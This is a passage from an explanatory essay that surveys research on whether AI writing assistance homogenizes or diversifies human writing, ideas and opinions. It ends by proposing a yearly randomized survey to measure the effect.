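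Abdulhai and colleagues found a change in the other direction. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Heavy users were 69% more likely to write an essay that took no side than people without the AI, while light users wrote much like those without it.

The study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the AI write for them. If light users took a neutral position as often as people without AI, the increase across all 55 would have been only about a third. A sample this small could easily produce such a difference by chance.

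The two results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues gave the AI each writer's position, which it stated more forcefully. Abdulhai and colleagues let people ask for an essay without first taking a position, and an AI asked a general question may well answer that it depends.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection in a second test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three AI models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions, while the AI revisions changed them more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. The models were small and cheap, and newer ones may be better at following an instruction like that.

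AI can also make the views of people who check others' work more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of the same papers at ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. A detection tool had identified 21% of the conference's reviews as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and focused less on clarity and significance. If several reviewers of a paper rely on similar models, they may overlook the same faults.

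### Evidence that AI can widen discussion

Some experiments have found that AI can increase the diversity of ideas. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people who saw many AI-generated ideas produced a more varied collection of ideas than people who saw none. When the AI ideas were labelled as such, two ideas from the group that saw many of them differed more than two from the comparison group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect.

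AI can also bring in arguments that nobody in a discussion has made. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two British studies, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a chatbot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) found that, in small groups discussing controversial political topics, AI-suggested messages could reduce people's tendency to sort themselves by opinion. Changes in the diversity of opinions around each person were not clearly related to how much that person used the suggestions.

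AI's effect on diversity also depends on the tool's design. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), researchers gave people story ideas from AI systems playing different characters, and the stories did not become more alike. The study was smaller than Doshi and Hauser's and could have missed a modest effect. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares shared and personalised assistants theoretically and works out when personalisation can preserve differences between authors.

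Researchers also disagree about how repetitive the models themselves are. Earlier work described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as for a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this work compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, and any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a bread recipe. They also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. They conclude that the published evidence has not established the hivemind, but not that it is a myth.

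Proof that AI models produce repetitive text would not show that the people who use them do too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Most people who use AI combine its writing with their own, and may reject its suggestions or add their own experience.

AI seems to make people's writing more alike when they let it write for them, but it can make discussion more varied when it supplies ideas or arguments they would not have thought of. There is much less evidence about whether AI changes the range of opinions people hold. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, while the feedback loops in the two models would take many rounds.

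### A yearly test

Researchers could measure AI's effect on the diversity of views directly by asking a large random sample of people the same questions every year. Half, chosen at random, would answer with whatever AI tools they normally use, and half without any. Some would be factual questions with known but unfamiliar answers, so that researchers could measure how strongly people's errors were correlated. If AI raised that correlation from 0.05 to 0.2, the average of 1,000 people's answers would be about as accurate as the average of five independent answers, instead of about 20.

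For moral questions, which have no agreed answers, researchers could count the different reasons people give and record which ones appear only among people who answered without AI. They would need a large sample to detect a reason that only one person in 500 gives.

Comparing survey answers written with and without AI would become less informative over time. People who answered without AI would still have read AI-written articles and talked to friends who used it, so answers could become more alike within both groups while the difference between the groups stayed small. Researchers would also need to compare the answers with open-ended surveys from before 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Nobody can collect more of those now, so the existing ones are worth preserving.
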